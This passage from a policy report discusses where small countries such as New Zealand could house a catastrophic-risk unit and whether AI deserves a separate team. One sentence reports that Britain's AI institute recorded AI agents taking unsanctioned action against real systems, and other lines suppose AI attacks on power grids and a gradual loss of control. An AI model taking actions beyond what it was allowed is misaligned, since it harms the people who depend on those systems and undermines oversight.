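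A foreign business or hospital that relied on one of those models would have lost access to it for 19 days because of a decision in Washington. Analysis in Wellington or Singapore could not have prevented that, but it could have reduced the harm. A government can find out which essential services depend on a single foreign model, whether they can switch to another, and whether staff could do the work by hand until then. It could also keep a less capable open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, on computers in the country. This work is similar to deciding who gets diesel first in a shortage, and a government can do it without an AI company's permission.

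### Singapore and influence abroad

Singapore, with about six million people, is the best example of a small country that has invested in both foresight and AI testing. Its defence ministry began using scenario planning in the 1980s. After the 2003 SARS outbreak, the government started the Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning programme, which looks for early signs of shocks to national security. In 2009 the government added the Centre for Strategic Futures, a small think tank now part of the prime minister's office.

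Singapore's AI safety institute came much later, in May 2024, when the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University. IMDA and the National Research Foundation had set up the centre two years earlier with S$50 million, but that money was for its work on digital trust generally, so it does not show what the institute alone costs. Singapore thus keeps its engineers at a university and its generalists close to the prime minister, while Boyd and Wilson would put both in one unit.

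In April 2025 Singapore brought together more than 100 AI researchers, including some from the United States and China. The meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sorted the technical work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and keeping control of systems once they are in use. The aim was to identify research that rival countries and companies could share because none of them would gain by keeping it secret, such as better ways to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability.

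The Consensus shows that a small country can help to set an agenda. It does not commit governments to fund any of the research, and there is little evidence so far that it has changed what they do. In 2026 Singapore also proposed a UN convention and an incident-reporting scheme, but neither has been adopted. Singapore has had a more concrete influence on testing, because it led part of the network's exercise on AI agents. That exercise required engineers, whereas good diplomats can begin work on a convention. Singapore can bring American and Chinese researchers together in large part because of its relations with both countries, which an institute cannot create.

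The foresight teams' effect on decisions is harder to judge. Much of the published writing about them comes from people who ran them, and it describes their methods in more detail than the decisions they influenced. Peter Ho, a former head of the civil service who helped build the teams, has written about "black elephants", dangers that everyone can see but nobody wants to deal with. New Zealand's diesel stock was an example. Spotting a black elephant takes little foresight, so a foresight team is useful only if it can also get people to act.

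Small countries sometimes influence each other without a specialist unit. In May 2026, New Zealand and Singapore agreed not to restrict exports of fuel and other essential goods to each other during economic upheaval. Dodd (2026) pointed out in *How should NZ boost its fuel security?* that the deal also exposed New Zealand's dependence on fuel stored and refined overseas. Six months before the agreement, MBIE's Fuel Security Plan had committed officials to seek this kind of assurance. The agreement may have had other origins, but it is consistent with an existing department's analysis leading to action abroad.

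### A record that would settle the question

None of these cases can show how often advice changes a decision, because nobody kept a full record of the advice. A new unit could keep one from its first day. The record would list each recommendation's date, cost and estimated reduction in risk, along with the minister's answer and the reason for it. Someone outside the unit would check two years later whether the government had done what it promised.

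The log would also need to show what departments would have done without the unit's advice. Otherwise a unit could improve its score by recommending what they already planned to do. The responsible department could write down its plan before it sees the unit's advice. In the fuel case, the department's entry for 2024 might have read "update the National Fuel Plan, no ranking of customers". If the unit had then recommended a ranking and the department had produced one, the unit could fairly claim the credit.

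The reasons for refusal would be as useful as the successes. Jones's 2024 paper, for example, accepts the danger and gives cost as the reason for not acting. If most refusals gave that reason, the country would need money for protective measures more than it needed analysts. If ministers more often replied that they had never considered the problem, or that no department was responsible for it, a unit would be doing work that nobody else did.

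A country could get a useful answer within a few years. The earlier calculations assumed that a government might follow one in five of a separate unit's recommendations, or half of those from inside a department. Out of 20 recommendations, it would follow about four or about ten, a large enough difference to notice. Some recommendations matter far more than others, so the log should also record how much risk each one was expected to remove. Security advice could stay secret at first, and the parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence could check those entries until the government could publish them.

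## One unit for all catastrophic risks, or a separate one for AI

A unit can be expected to give good advice only on the risks it is assigned to study, so a government must decide whether AI belongs in the same team as pandemics, volcanoes and nuclear war. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson proposed a specialist unit to cover a range of AI risks, although the funding they suggested was also for analysing other catastrophic risks. They saw AI as one part of a general strategy for catastrophic risks, and wanted the work on it to feed into a mechanism for setting priorities among all of them. A government could study AI and the other risks in one unit, or give AI a separate body, which is what most AI safety institutes are. A small country may struggle to staff either kind of body, though a large one can afford both.

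### Comparing AI with other risks

Boyd and Wilson want governments to treat catastrophic risks as a portfolio. Money spent on AI risk can't be spent on vaccines, so officials should compare what each would achieve and focus on "the most important, not the merely important, risks". A team that studies only AI cannot show that AI deserves the next million dollars more than pandemics do, and its staff would have an interest in claiming that it does.

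Catastrophic risks are hard to compare because the evidence on them is uneven. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed six threats for the US government. They estimated that an asteroid large enough to devastate the world strikes about once every ten million years, and that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000 years. Estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no figure for AI because they found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling.

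A ranking would therefore compare a fairly reliable estimate with a guess. Officials could rank AI last because the evidence is thin, or first because nobody can rule out the worst outcomes. A general unit would have to choose a rule for handling this uncertainty and defend it in public, which is better than leaving each department to choose its own.

But officials can compare risks without putting everyone who studies them in one team. A finance ministry, for example, compares spending on hospitals and roads without running either. A separate AI unit could send its estimates to whoever advises on the whole budget, if everyone used the same methods. The portfolio argument therefore supports comparing risks in one place more strongly than it supports having a single unit.

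### Shared causes and shared remedies

AI can also make older dangers worse. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists warns that AI could increase the scale of cyberattacks and help chemical, biological and nuclear weapons spread. Boyd and Wilson wrote that advances like AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could raise the risk of an engineered pandemic. They also feared that AI might lead a nuclear power to misread a rival's intentions.

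Estimating such a risk takes several kinds of knowledge. The deaths to expect each year from viruses that people make with AI's help are roughly

*a* × *s* × *d*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the average number of deaths when one does. Intelligence analysts know most about *a*, AI testers about how much a model raises *s*, and epidemiologists about *d*. A combined unit could employ all three. Still, Britain's AI institute tests safeguards against biological misuse without belonging to a general risk unit, so an AI team can also hire or borrow biologists.

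Different disasters may also cause harm in the same few ways. In their April 2026 article, Boyd and Wilson used a figure by Jehn and colleagues to illustrate three common routes: a loss of sunlight, which ruins harvests; a loss of infrastructure, such as electricity and fuel supplies; and disease. Boyd and Wilson argued in 2025 that almost any global catastrophe would also disrupt New Zealand's trade. A country can prepare for these common effects without predicting which disaster will cause them.

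Backup communications are a good example. To prepare for natural hazards, DPMC and the Ministry for the Environment suggested equipping schools, marae (Māori meeting grounds) and other public buildings as emergency hubs, with solar panels, batteries and satellite equipment. If the government also gave the hubs short-range radios, they could reach one another without satellites or the phone network.

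If an AI agent shut down the electricity grid and the phone network, hospitals could still send messages through the hubs, as long as the radios did not run on the same software. A severe solar storm could also cut the power, but it might damage satellites, and then only the radios would work. If a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere stopped trade, phone companies would gradually run short of spare parts and generator diesel, and officials might need the hubs for months to organise food deliveries. In a pandemic the phones would probably keep working, so the hubs would add little.

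The table uses invented figures to show why this matters for the budget. It assumes that the hubs and radios cost NZ$10 million a year.

| Catastrophe | Chance each year | Loss the hubs would prevent | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attack on power and phones | 2% | NZ$200 million | NZ$4 million |
| Severe solar storm | 1% | NZ$300 million | NZ$3 million |
| Nuclear war in the northern hemisphere | 0.5% | NZ$1 billion | NZ$5 million |
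| All three | | | NZ$12 million |

A team that looked at all three catastrophes would recommend the hubs, but three separate teams would each reject them, because no single catastrophe justifies their cost.

The savings can be added together like this only if the events are separate. New Zealand's risk register has one entry for major cyber incidents and another that includes AI-automated cyberattacks. An analyst who counted the same attack under both would overstate the hubs' value for money. A combined unit should be more likely to notice this double counting.

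Some AI dangers don't follow any of these routes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six kinds of AI catastrophe. Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction overlap with older risks, but sudden and gradual loss of control over AI have no close equivalent among natural disasters. If people slowly hand decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back, a food reserve or a radio network will not help. A unit that studied only the common routes would miss these loss-of-control risks.

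### Why AI may need its own team

Testing AI models takes rare skills, so a general unit with only one AI engineer might have nobody who could check that engineer's tests for faults. Policy questions can be just as specialised. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar consulted 24 American experts in AI technology and policy about which measures would reduce the risk, a question to which an expert on volcanoes could have contributed little.

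AI also changes much faster than most other risks. A good estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt will still be useful in ten years. When Willis and colleagues wrote their 2024 assessment, they had little evidence about AI, but by July 2026 Britain's institute had recorded AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems. A unit that reviewed every risk once a year could easily be several months behind on AI.

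Supporters of a separate team also worry that a general unit could end up spending most of its time on familiar natural hazards such as floods, even if its mandate included AI. Storms and earthquakes happen often, and ministers want answers about them straight away. Geologists can also quantify the risks they study, which AI analysts often can't do.

### Testing the claim on New Zealand

New Zealand's risk register does not show this drift. The 2025 version lists 14 hazards and 11 national security threats. Only seven of these 25 risks are physical natural hazards, such as earthquakes, droughts and wildfires, and another three are diseases or pests. The rest include bank failures, trade disruption, terrorism, foreign interference and armed conflict. DPMC now counts 28 risks, but its table still has 25 rows, probably because the count treats water, telecommunications, transport and energy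 failures as four risks instead of one.

The list has moved towards AI. An earlier version, on the website of New Zealand's Cabinet Office, had 42 risks and no entry for AI. Twelve of the risks were natural and environmental hazards, including soil damage and the depletion of fisheries. By 2025 officials had merged or removed several of these and added an entry on technological disruption.

However, that entry contains little detail on AI. It also covers autonomous systems, biotechnology and quantum technology. Its title refers to both the adoption and the misuse of technology, but its specific examples are all of misuse, such as disinformation and automated cyberattacks. None describes an AI system causing a disaster by accident. DPMC coordinates the work on this risk, but its table has no link to further information about it, although it has links for earthquakes, tsunamis and volcanoes.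 The entry on armed conflict has no link either, so AI is not the only threat with little public detail.

The November 2025 briefing on hazards fits the claim better. It covered pandemics, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms. Officials chose these six because they could be catastrophic or because they happen so often that the damage adds up. They could give figures for several, such as a 75% chance that the Alpine Fault will rupture in the next 50 years.

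They described how AI could detect earthquakes or find survivors under rubble, and warned that New Zealand relies on technology from a handful of foreign companies. But they did not discuss AI as a possible cause of a catastrophe. Their reason was that the briefing covered only hazards, and a separate one had covered national security in 2023. Boyd and Wilson found this understandable on administrative grounds but thought it left an important gap. In their view, the 2023 briefing discussed global crises in general terms and did not work out the practical consequences for the country.

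Wilson and colleagues had criticised the draft for neglecting AI catastrophes, nuclear war, volcanic winter and extreme pandemics. After consulting the public, officials added a passage on another natural hazard, a huge eruption abroad that could cool the planet and ruin harvests. The final version still had nothing on AI catastrophes or nuclear winter.

The briefing is only a partial test, because a general catastrophic risk unit did not write it. Two departments began it for a hazards board, so they had little reason to include AI. The drift came from how the government had divided the work, and a unit with AI named in its mandate might have behaved differently.

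### The American assessment

The United States has tried something closer to the work of a general unit. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risks. The law's examples of these risks, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, included "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. The department commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs for it. The resulting report, by Willis and colleagues, covered AI alongside asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

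Without such an instruction, FEMA's work can look more like the drift that critics fear. The agency also runs a National Risk Index. *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, presents the index as a guide to natural disasters.

The assessment benefited from looking at several risks together. Willis and colleagues concluded that AI amplifies the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, which they might have missed by studying only one of them. But in their summary of ways to reduce each risk, they marked response and recovery as "not applicable" for AI, because the possible routes to an AI disaster and its outcomes were too uncertain. For nuclear war, they suggested stockpiling food and medical supplies.

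That seems too pessimistic. They had themselves warned that AI could destabilise critical infrastructure, and a country can prepare for a long power cut without knowing whether AI will cause it. Someone working on AI full time might have pointed this out.

The law seems to have led to little. The department published the assessment at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the law's deadline of December 2023, according to Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*. The next one is not due until December 2033. The law also ordered a strategy for meeting people's basic needs in a catastrophe, including one that knocked out several kinds of infrastructure for a long time. Such a strategy would have been useful whatever the cause of the catastrophe, but none appears to be public.

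The U.S. Congress had considered a stronger arrangement. The original bill would have set up a committee of government agencies to assess the risks and develop the strategy, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final law instead required agencies to coordinate on the assessment.

FEMA's own future then came into doubt. President Trump called for the agency to be dissolved in its current form on the fourth day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The agency has also reported staff shortages. Specialist AI work has not necessarily been better protected. In October 2026, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* called on the government to rebuild its expertise.

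The American case shows that a general assessment can include AI when the law requires it. It is poor evidence about standing units, because the government paid for a single report and no permanent team had the job of updating it or pressing for action. A report every ten years might be enough for supervolcanoes but is nearly useless for AI.

### A small AI cell inside a general unit

A small country could put a few AI specialists inside a general risk unit. In a team of ten, three might work only on AI. One would be an engineer to run simple tests and commission harder ones. Another would follow the work of foreign institutes, and the third would turn the findings into estimates for the rest of the unit.

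RAND organised its 2024 assessment in a similar way. Seven people worked on themes common to all the risks, and one to three specialists studied each threat, with two for AI and three for supervolcanoes. RAND also has a permanent division for global and emerging risks that includes research centres on AI. This shows how general and AI-specific work can be combined, but RAND is a large research organisation, so its example doesn't show whether three people would be enough.

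The cell would need protection from the rest of the unit's work. Its posts should be reserved for AI, and the director should be able to move its staff to other hazards only briefly, in an emergency. It should also revise its estimates whenever an important model or warning appears, without waiting for the yearly review. Once a year, the whole unit would compare possible measures and look for ones that help with several risks, like the emergency hubs.

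Three people could still be too few. If the engineer resigned, the cell might be unable to judge a test for months. Ministers might also treat its staff as their general AI advisers and ask them about topics such as chatbots in schools. A country that wants to lead international tests, as Singapore has done, needs a larger engineering team and has good reason to keep it separate. A microstate with only one part-time official has no real choice between the designs.

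For a country of New Zealand's size, the cell looks like the better starting point. It keeps some AI expertise in one place and makes it easier to find measures that address several risks. The government could review it after three years, using standards it set at the start.

The cell should probably become a separate team if the AI staff have spent more than a third of their time on other hazards, or have often taken months to update their estimates after a major finding abroad. It should probably also separate if the yearly comparison has produced hardly any shared measures and has never led the government to move money between risks, since these are the main benefits of combining. The government should keep the cell within the unit if its estimates have stayed current and the unit has regularly found measures that a team working only on AI would have rejected.

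An exercise could provide evidence sooner. The unit and a country with a separate AI institute could each work through the same scenario, such as an AI attack on the electricity grid during a flu epidemic. Outside judges would compare how well each understood the attack and whether it noticed that hospitals were already full. One exercise would not settle the question, especially if the other country were much richer, but repeated exercises could show whether the unit was missing technical details or the institute was overlooking the rest of the crisis.

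## Where in the administration a unit could sit

The choice of who employs a unit's staff affects who hears their advice and how soon. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson suggested that the prime minister's department (DPMC), the foreign ministry or the business ministry could house the unit. In 2021 they compared eight structures and preferred one outside the government, in which a parliamentary commissioner would work with a select committee (a standing group of MPs). The commissioner would be an independent officer who reports to parliament, not to ministers.

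The table compares eleven possible locations for a unit in a country about the size of New Zealand. "Closeness" means how fast the staff could get a warning to a minister able to act on it, and "reach" means how easily they could get answers from every department. Most of the weaknesses come from Boyd and Wilson's 2021 comparison, which did not include foreign ministries, business ministries or universities. The ratings are rough judgements, and a good director or a supportive prime minister could change several of them.

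| Home | Closeness to decisions | Openness | Technical recruitment | Reach across departments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's department | High | Low | Medium | High | Politics and urgent work come first |
| Foreign ministry | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Little contact with hospitals, power companies and other services at home |
| Business ministry | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Also promotes the use of AI |
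| New ministry for the future | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Works for one minister and has trouble influencing the rest |
| Science adviser's office | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Priorities change with the adviser |
| Staff in every ministry | High | Low | Low | Low | Nobody compares the risks |
| Auditor-general | Low | High | Low | High | Would end up auditing its own advice |
| Commission | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Ministers can ignore it |
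| Parliamentary commissioner | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Ministers can ignore it |
| Select committee | Medium | High | Low | Medium | MPs have little time and their own agendas |
| University | Low | High | High | Low | No right to see secret information |

Units closest to ministers tend to be the least open to public scrutiny. If a foreign institute warned that a new AI model could break into the software that runs electricity grids, analysts in the prime minister's department could brief the prime minister in private the same afternoon. A parliamentary commissioner might take months to publish a report, but MPs, journalists and engineers could check it. The briefing would be more useful that week, but the report would be more useful if ministers had ignored the grid's weaknesses for years.

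### Homes inside the government

DPMC already has a team working on national risks. Boyd and Wilson saw that such a team could alert the prime minister directly and deal with problems that affect every ministry. But they objected that a government could use it for political ends and that it tended to treat risks as security secrets. The secrecy objection is weaker now that DPMC publishes the risk register.

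Urgent work may be a bigger problem. Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet sets up temporary taskforces for new priorities, and in 2026–27 it is leading one on fuel supply. The department also works on nuclear-powered submarines, disaster management and violence against women. A large country can do all this and still have a few people studying unlikely disasters. In a small country, those people would be the obvious staff to borrow for the next emergency, and their own work would stop until it was over.

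The case for the foreign ministry is that global dangers need a global response, and diplomats need good advice to help organise one. In 2020 Boyd and Wilson pointed to the part New Zealand's foreign ministry played in the Christchurch Call, an international effort to remove terrorist content from the internet. A foreign ministry would suit a unit that mainly negotiated treaties on AI better than one that worked on domestic preparation. New Zealand's ministry, for instance, left domestic preparation out of its 2025 report on the Middle East.

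A business ministry knows the technology companies and may find it easier to hire from them. But New Zealand's business ministry, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), also has the job of promoting AI.

Some New Zealanders have suggested a new ministry for the future. Boyd and Wilson thought this might bring more experts together than any other option, but expected its minister to influence the advice. A separate ministry would also need a lot of administration for ten analysts.

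The case for a science adviser's office is stronger. Making decisions when nobody knows the odds is a specialised skill, and Boyd and Wilson suggested that one expert team could offer it to every ministry, much as the Treasury offers economic advice. An adviser with university contacts should also be able to recruit scientists. But the work depends on one person's interests. In New Zealand, for example, the *Understanding Risk* reports ended with Peter Gluckman's term. According to Boyd and Wilson, the foresight team in Britain's Government Office for Science works on projects that a department will champion. Another problem, then, is that the office might never study a risk that belongs to no department, although finding such risks is one of the main reasons to have a unit.

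The government could also put a futures adviser in every ministry. These advisers would know their own sectors, and long-term thinking could become part of ordinary work. Boyd and Wilson feared that the advisers would give most of their attention to familiar problems and overlook strange ones. Someone would also still have to compare the risks across ministries. A small country with ten analysts and twenty ministries could give each ministry only one half-time adviser.

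### Homes outside ministers' control

Gluckman and Anne Bardsley wanted the Auditor-General to oversee the assessment of national risks. The office already exists, has wide powers and reports to Parliament. Its review of pandemic planning also showed that auditors can find failures that departments have missed. Boyd and Wilson worried that risk assessment might not get enough attention among the office's many other duties. The office also could not fairly judge whether something it had recommended, such as a diesel reserve, was worth the money. The Auditor-General is therefore better suited to checking a unit's work than to doing it.

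A commission would have its own staff and could have a legal duty to report publicly. New Zealand once had a Commission for the Future, but Robert Muldoon's government abolished it in the early 1980s. The Climate Change Commission recently faced the threat of abolition too. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, relayed a columnist's view that the coalition could no longer abolish that commission because the coalition needed the Opportunity Party's votes.

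Finland, which has fewer than six million people, has a 17-member parliamentary Committee for the Future that acts as a think tank on technology and long-term policy. The government writes a report on the future once in each election cycle, and Parliament helps prepare it. The 2018 report was about the future of work. A select committee can hold inquiries and is likely to outlast any one government. But its members face elections and have their own interests. Boyd and Wilson thought New Zealand's Parliament had made too little use of experts, and that a committee alone would not be enough.

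The unit could sit in a university, as Singapore's AI testers do. A university can offer engineers computers, colleagues and the freedom to publish. Boyd and Wilson noted that New Zealand has few institutions outside government that develop long-term views, and a unit at a university could help fill that gap. However, academics cannot make the energy ministry tell them which software the grid uses, and no minister has to read what they write. A university is therefore a poor place for a unit that must get departments to change their plans, though it would suit a laboratory.

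### Why Boyd and Wilson chose a parliamentary commissioner

In 2021 Boyd and Wilson turned each of the seven problems they had found in the government's handling of extreme risks into a requirement for the new body. They judged that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lacked transparency, a science adviser's team was not central enough, and a select committee was too political. A new commissioner could meet all seven requirements if the law creating the office was well designed.

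The commissioner would deal only with extreme risks and have clear responsibility for advising on them. The law could require regular public reports and give the commissioner a duty to represent future generations. Elections and the news cycle would affect the commissioner less than they affect a minister's staff. The parliamentary select committee would hear regularly from the commissioner and could hold inquiries into the commissioner's findings. The commissioner could also help departments with the long-term briefings that a 2020 law requires them to publish every three years. That help might have filled some of the gaps in the briefing on hazards.

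Boyd and Wilson's comparison was slightly uneven, because they judged existing bodies partly on their record but their proposed parliamentary commissioner on what a good law might achieve. They marked a commission down because it would be outside the core of government and easy to ignore, but admitted that their commissioner would have the same weakness. They wrote that ministers sometimes seem to ignore the parliamentary commissioner for the environment, on whom they modelled the role. They also wanted the new body to be close to the prime minister, which would be difficult for an officer of Parliament. They accepted that other structures could work if a government designed them to meet the same requirements.

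Wales has had a commissioner for future generations under a law passed in 2015. Boyd and Wilson searched the commissioner's website and found only three documents containing the word "catastrophic" and none containing "existential". The summary of the commissioner's main report, from 2020, focused on the environment, jobs, transport and wellbeing. A commissioner for the long term may therefore do little about catastrophes unless the law names them.

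A commissioner would be most useful when ministers have neglected a cheap measure, such as ranking fuel customers, because a commissioner could ask about it in public every year. For an urgent warning about an AI model, someone already in the prime minister's department would be much more useful.

### Three lines of defence

One British proposal is meant to combine inside advice with outside scrutiny. In *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (2021), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, adapted a system that banks and other companies use to manage risk. The proposal came out shortly before the British dispute over a chief risk officer, and would make that officer part of a larger system.

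The first line would be eight new units of two to six civil servants, each managing extreme risks day to day inside an existing department. The AI unit would have three people and sit in the business department. The others would cover biological threats, extreme climate change, defence and cyber security, the electricity grid, research, the government's own methods of managing risk, and international work. Ord insisted that each unit should be fully part of its department, not controlled from the centre of government.

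A chief risk officer with an office of ten staff would be the second line. The officer would assign each risk to a minister, hold that minister to account and check whether the department's plan was good enough. The office would rate both how likely each event was and how badly the country would cope with it.

The third line would be an independent institute with 13 staff and the power to raise its own money. It would audit the system and make recommendations, which the chief risk officer would be expected to carry out.

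The chief risk officer would report to both the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and a committee chaired by the head of the institute. Ord took this idea from companies, where a chief risk officer often reports to both the chief executive and an independent board member. If the Cabinet Secretary wanted to suppress an embarrassing warning, the officer could still take it to the committee.

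Suppose the AI unit learns that many hospitals depend on one foreign AI model. It tells the chief risk officer, who makes the health minister responsible for a backup plan and checks that the plan exists. A year later, the institute's experts examine whether hospitals could work without the model. At each stage, someone has a reason to notice poor work at the stage before.

Ord's design needs a lot of people to talk to one another. His staff lists include 48 posts, 17 of them mainly for coordinating with other officials or outside groups. The AI unit would have a head and two coordinators, but no post specifically for an engineer. Ord suggested putting six AI experts in a separate body to track progress in the technology. The institute would also be less independent than it looks, because it would audit a system built partly on its own recommendations.

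### The same design in a country of one million

Britain has nearly 70 million people. If a country of one million copied Ord's design in proportion to its population, it would have less than one full-time post for the whole system, so it must merge most of the roles. Ord's design already has one person in the chief risk officer's team covering both the electricity grid and international work. The table shows one way to merge the roles further.

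| Part of Ord's design | Posts in Britain | In a country of one million |
|---|---|---|
| Eight departmental units | 24 | Three or four named officials, who do this work alongside their existing jobs |
| Chief risk officer's office | 11 | Three full-time staff in the prime minister's department, whose head is also the chief risk officer |
| Independent institute | 13 | The auditor-general checks the system, with outside experts on short contracts |

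One official could cover AI, cyber security and the electricity grid, since an AI attack on the grid would involve all three. A health ministry official could cover both natural pandemics and engineered viruses. A public service where the people concerned already know each other would not need most of the coordinators. The three central staff would take over the institute's research and recommendations, and could consult a university or a regional institute on technical questions.

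The audit must stay separate, so the person who judges a plan should not have written it or work for the person who did. Personal ties could still compromise an auditor in a country this small, so it would be worth paying someone from another country to examine the system every two years. The official whose job is to increase the use of AI should not also decide how dangerous it is. The chief risk officer also still needs a second boss. There is no independent institute to provide one, so the chair of a parliamentary committee could fill that role.

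New Zealand could put a unit of about ten people in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) and publish most of its work. A select committee would question the director every year, and the Auditor-General would check whether departments had acted on the advice they accepted. The unit would have less independence than a parliamentary commissioner, but its warnings would reach ministers sooner. If ministers used their control of DPMC to suppress the unit's findings, a commissioner would be the better choice.

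### Australia's two AI bodies

Australia has recently created two AI bodies in different parts of its administration. The AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department. It tests new AI models and applications, helps regulators and other agencies respond to risks, and works on international rules.

The industry minister, Tim Ayres, defended keeping the institute inside a government department. He trusted the department to give "frank and fearless advice" and said Britain and Canada had also put their institutes inside departments, according to AAP's *AI on a budget*. The institute would advise the government but would not be a regulator. The British and Canadian examples show that the arrangement is normal, but not that it protects advice ministers dislike.

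Australia's Office of AI opened in the prime minister's department on 15 July 2026. Its job is to coordinate the agencies that are designing a national AI standard and putting it into law, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The standard will include copyright protection for Australian artists and writers and rules on large data centres' energy and water use. The office is also meant to help companies train AI models in Australia.

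Experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *Should NZ copy Australia's 'Office of AI'?* disagreed about Australia's new office. Joel Pearson, a neuroscientist at the University of New South Wales, thought the prime minister's department was the right place for it because AI affects all of society, not only industry. Raffaele Ciriello, who studies business information systems at the University of Sydney, complained that the government still treated AI mainly as a way to attract investment and did little to reduce the risks.

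A government could have an excellent AI office and still have nobody weighing catastrophic risks against each other. The institute can find out whether a model is dangerous, and the office can get ministries to agree on rules for data centres. But neither body's published tasks include comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, or deciding whether a backup for the electricity grid is worth more than a stock of vaccines.

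An AI office may not deal with risk at all. South Australia set up an Office for AI under its treasury, with a director and four staff, to fund trials of AI that might cut costs and improve services, according to iTnews' *SA gov establishes 'Office for AI'*. Its purpose is almost the opposite of a catastrophic risk unit's, though a small country might give such a unit a team of about the same size.

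### New Zealand's parties after the 2026 election

New Zealand's Labour Party published its plan for an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) on 9 September 2026, less than two months after Australia opened its own. According to MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *Labour unveils AI Action Plan* (2026), the plan borrowed heavily from Australia's, and Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, defended the similarity by saying that common rules would give businesses in both countries more certainty.

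Labour also promised to make a senior minister responsible for AI and to publish a work programme for the whole government. A panel of outsiders, including technical experts, unions, artists and Māori representatives, would advise ministers directly. Labour gave no cost for the plan. The office would use existing resources, so its staff would have to come from other work. If they came from DPMC's risk team, the country could end up with less analysis of catastrophic risks than before.

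Labour's office could still become more like a risk unit, since identifying emerging risks is one of its six tasks. A government could give that task to two or three people and exempt them from work on procurement and workforce plans. They would also need permission to study how AI might worsen pandemics or war.

Alistair Knott, an AI professor in Wellington, told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand could build an AI office from two institutions it was already developing, a central agency for digital services and a national centre of AI expertise that MBIE was setting up. Knott declared an interest, as a member of a group applying for money from MBIE's AI fund. Using these institutions would be quick, but neither specialises in the other catastrophic risks.

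The Greens also wanted to start with an office in DPMC, but planned for it to grow into an independent commission. National preferred to leave the work with existing departments. Its technology spokesperson, Penny Simmonds, wanted New Zealand to be a "fast follower" of good practice elsewhere and warned against regulating hypothetical dangers, News Wire reported. A risk unit would have to study such dangers, but it could do so without regulating them.

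David Seymour, the leader of ACT, saw little need for Labour's proposed online safety regulator, but he wanted someone in government to monitor developments overseas so that New Zealand could follow them quickly. That role is close to the minimum for a country that relies on foreign analysis, which is a named official. New Zealand First did not respond to questions in August for The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?*.

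The final election count on 27 November gave National, ACT and New Zealand First 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to News Wire's *Winston Peters stays silent as coalition talks with Opportunity begin* (2026). Christopher Luxon had repeatedly ruled out working with the Opportunity Party during the campaign, but he met its leader, Qiulae Wong, two days after the count. Oliver thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. Wong had not ruled out another election, according to Xinhua's *New Zealand PM says coalition negotiations could take time after election deadlock* (2026).

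By 1 December the four parties were still far apart. Chapman (2026) reported in *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* that Opportunity did not want New Zealand First's leader, Winston Peters, to be foreign minister, and that it wanted to protect a tribunal on Māori land and treaty claims that ACT had campaigned to close. The parties have disputes like these to settle, so AI is unlikely to be a priority in the talks. A government led by National would probably not create a separate AI office, but it could appoint the person Seymour described without a new agency or law.

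## How independent a unit should be, and whether it lasts

Wherever a unit is housed, it will sometimes reach conclusions that ministers, AI companies or allied governments would rather keep quiet. Sooner or later, a government will also ask whether the unit is worth its cost. Independence is the usual answer to both problems, but a unit can be independent of one group and still depend heavily on another, and each kind of independence has drawbacks.

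### Independent of whom?

A unit is independent of ministers if it can choose what to study and publish what it finds. A law can give the director both rights and let only parliament remove the director, and only for reasons listed in the law. But ministers confide less in people who may criticise them in public, so the unit might learn that every hospital will use the same AI system only after the government has signed the contract.

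Elections are a separate problem, because a new government may drop work that the old one valued. Giving the director a fixed term helps. New Zealand elects its parliament every three years, so a five-year term will always span at least one election. A multi-year budget makes it harder to cut the unit's funding unnoticed. But the country may then be stuck with a poor director, and ministers cannot move the unit's money to something more urgent.

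Independence from AI companies depends mostly on conflict-of-interest rules. The unit could refuse company funding, ban its staff from owning shares in AI developers, publish a list of its meetings with them, and make staff wait a year before joining a company they have assessed. Strict rules will put off some of the few people who can do the work.

A small country also needs some independence from its foreign partners, since it will get most of its technical evidence from them. This requires a second source for important findings, someone who can rerun a simple test, and written terms on what the unit may publish. Domestic law cannot secure this independence. These measures will duplicate some work and may annoy an ally.

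### Silenced or ignored

The first kind of independence causes the most argument, because ministers can silence a unit close to them and ignore one further away. Boyd and Wilson gave a New Zealand example of each in 2021. The Public Health Advisory Committee was an in-house body with a legal mandate, but an unsupportive National government made it powerless. They cited Pharmac, the arm's-length agency that buys the country's medicines, as the kind of body whose advice a government can ignore.

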